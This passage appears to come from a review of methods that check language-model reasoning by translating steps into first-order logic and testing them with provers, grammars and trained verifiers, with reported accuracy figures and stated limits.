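If a system translates a whole problem at once, one bad formula can make all of it unusable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) avoids this by translating each step separately. A model proposes a proof tree in English and a verdict of true, false or uncertain. For each step, a program translates the claim and the premises it cites, and a theorem prover tests whether the claim follows. The system keeps the steps that pass. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover then tries to prove the statement or its negation from the original premises and the kept steps. The system never overrides a verdict of true or false.

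Language models often stop reasoning too early, and a prover can help with this. On ProverQA, whose problems need six to nine steps, five recent models gave up on 47% of the statements that the premises proved or disproved. The prover settled many of these, which raised the average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. The best competing method scored 73.9%.

The prover accepted 93% of the proposed steps across three of the four test sets. It rejected 2.8% of the steps that applied a single rule, but more than a fifth of those that combined several inferences or restated a premise in other words. A rejected step may therefore be sound. The prover may also accept a step that rests on a bad translation, because the program tests only whether the formulas are well formed and use their vocabulary consistently. Canoğlu and Qara name these undetected errors as a limit of their method.

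The prover changed 378 verdicts, of which 326 became right and 52 were wrong. In 41 of those 52, the translated premises contradicted each other, and in first-order logic anything follows from a contradiction. One cause was reading "either … or" as allowing both. When the phrase is in a rule's condition, that reading makes the rule wrongly apply when both alternatives are true.

Definite clauses alone can't contradict one another, so a mistranslation into that form adds false conclusions but never makes everything provable. In richer logics, contradictory premises can make everything provable, so a program can test for contradictions before it uses the premises. VeriCoT runs this test on each premise it adds. A consistent mistranslation, such as the one about Anna, would still pass.

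### Comparing the translation with a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tests a model's translation of a sentence into first-order logic. Separately, a program analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, and turns each possible reading into a formula. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these. If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. FOL-Proof rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading the system can express, and abstains if it can't finish the search.

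Many sentences have more than one reading. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one. A test against a single reference formula would mark one of these readings wrong, but FOL-Proof accepts both.

It would reject `lives_in(anna, porto)` as a translation of "Anna is from Porto", because the relation in the formula has to match a word in the sentence. For the same reason, it would reject that formula for "Anna resides in Porto", where it is correct, unless someone had set up the vocabulary in advance. The alternative is to translate both sentences literally and add rules:

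```
lives_in(X,T) ← resides_in(X,T)
lives_in(X,T) ← from(X,T)
```

The first rule is harmless, but the second is clearly doubtful. The judgement that was hidden in the translation is now an explicit premise, so anyone who reads the proof can see it and dispute it.

Clark and Katz tested whether FOL-Proof detects small errors, such as a missing "not" or a reversed implication. It rejected all of the nearly 50,000 altered formulas in three test sets. On the set with long sentences, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model used as a judge, accepted half of the wrong translations.

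FOL-Proof made a few mistakes on translations that models had produced. For sentences such as "Some birds do not fly", it accepted the formula for "no bird flies". The grammar permits this reading, but English speakers would rarely mean it.

Clark and Katz let a Horn-clause program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in it. This restriction leaves many questions unanswered.

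| Test set | Questions answered | Correct when answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% |

Without certification, the program answered 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions correctly by using the first translation it could run, but about one in seven of its answers was wrong. Certification leaves so many questions unanswered because one failed sentence blocks the whole problem. If a problem had 16 sentences and each had an independent 92% chance of passing, all 16 would pass only 26% of the time.

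These results come from simple, artificial English. Clark and Katz prepared settings for each test set with the help of a language model and tested them on some of the problems in that set. They note that their program covers only a controlled part of the language. A news article or a contract would contain many sentences that FOL-Proof can't analyse, and it would abstain on those.

### Which remedies help?

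Asking a model to retry a rejected translation does little by itself. When Clark and Katz returned 500 rejected translations to a model without saying what was wrong, it corrected 4.8% of them within three attempts. It corrected 22.8% when given a short diagnosis and 62.6% when shown the nearest formulas from the grammar. Those formulas included a correct one the model could copy, so the last result depends mainly on the grammar.

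Some systems use a round trip, in which they translate a formula back into English, translate that English into a formula again, and compare the two formulas. This can't catch the mistake about Anna, because the comparison doesn't include the original sentence. `lives_in(anna, porto)` becomes "Anna lives in Porto", which becomes `lives_in(anna, porto)` again, so the two formulas match. In Clark and Katz's tests, such a round trip rejected only 22% of the altered formulas on ProofWriter.

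A separate model trained to find errors does better than a model checking its own work. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained one to check each reasoning step before the next begins. Each step must be a single relation between two things, such as "Anna – lives in – Porto", supported by the given passages. On three test sets, this raised the accuracy of final answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative. Letting models check their own steps lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%. But the trained verifier is still a language model, so its approval is evidence that a step is correct, not a proof. The accuracy of final answers also doesn't show how many bad steps the verifier misses.

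Kwon and colleagues also found that some published questions lack a complete chain of evidence. Their program could not connect the passages to the official answer for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the test set. The program may have missed some connections. But a careful system should abstain when the evidence really is incomplete, and an ordinary test would count that as a failure.

The most direct remedy is to show people the source of each leaf:

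```
lives_in(anna, porto)                     "Anna is from Porto …"
city_of(porto, portugal)                  "Porto is a city in northern Portugal."
official_language(portugal, portuguese)   "Portuguese is the official language of Portugal."
```

A checker has already verified the deduction, so the reader only has to compare three short pairs, and the mismatch in the first is easy to see. CERTIFY's certificates list a passage for each requirement, and VeriCoT lists its premises in English, so both already provide most of what such a display needs. People won't always agree about the comparison, though. When one of CERTIFY's authors graded 135 links between passages and requirements without seeing Gemini's grades, the two sets of grades differed on 20, mostly because Gemini's were stricter.
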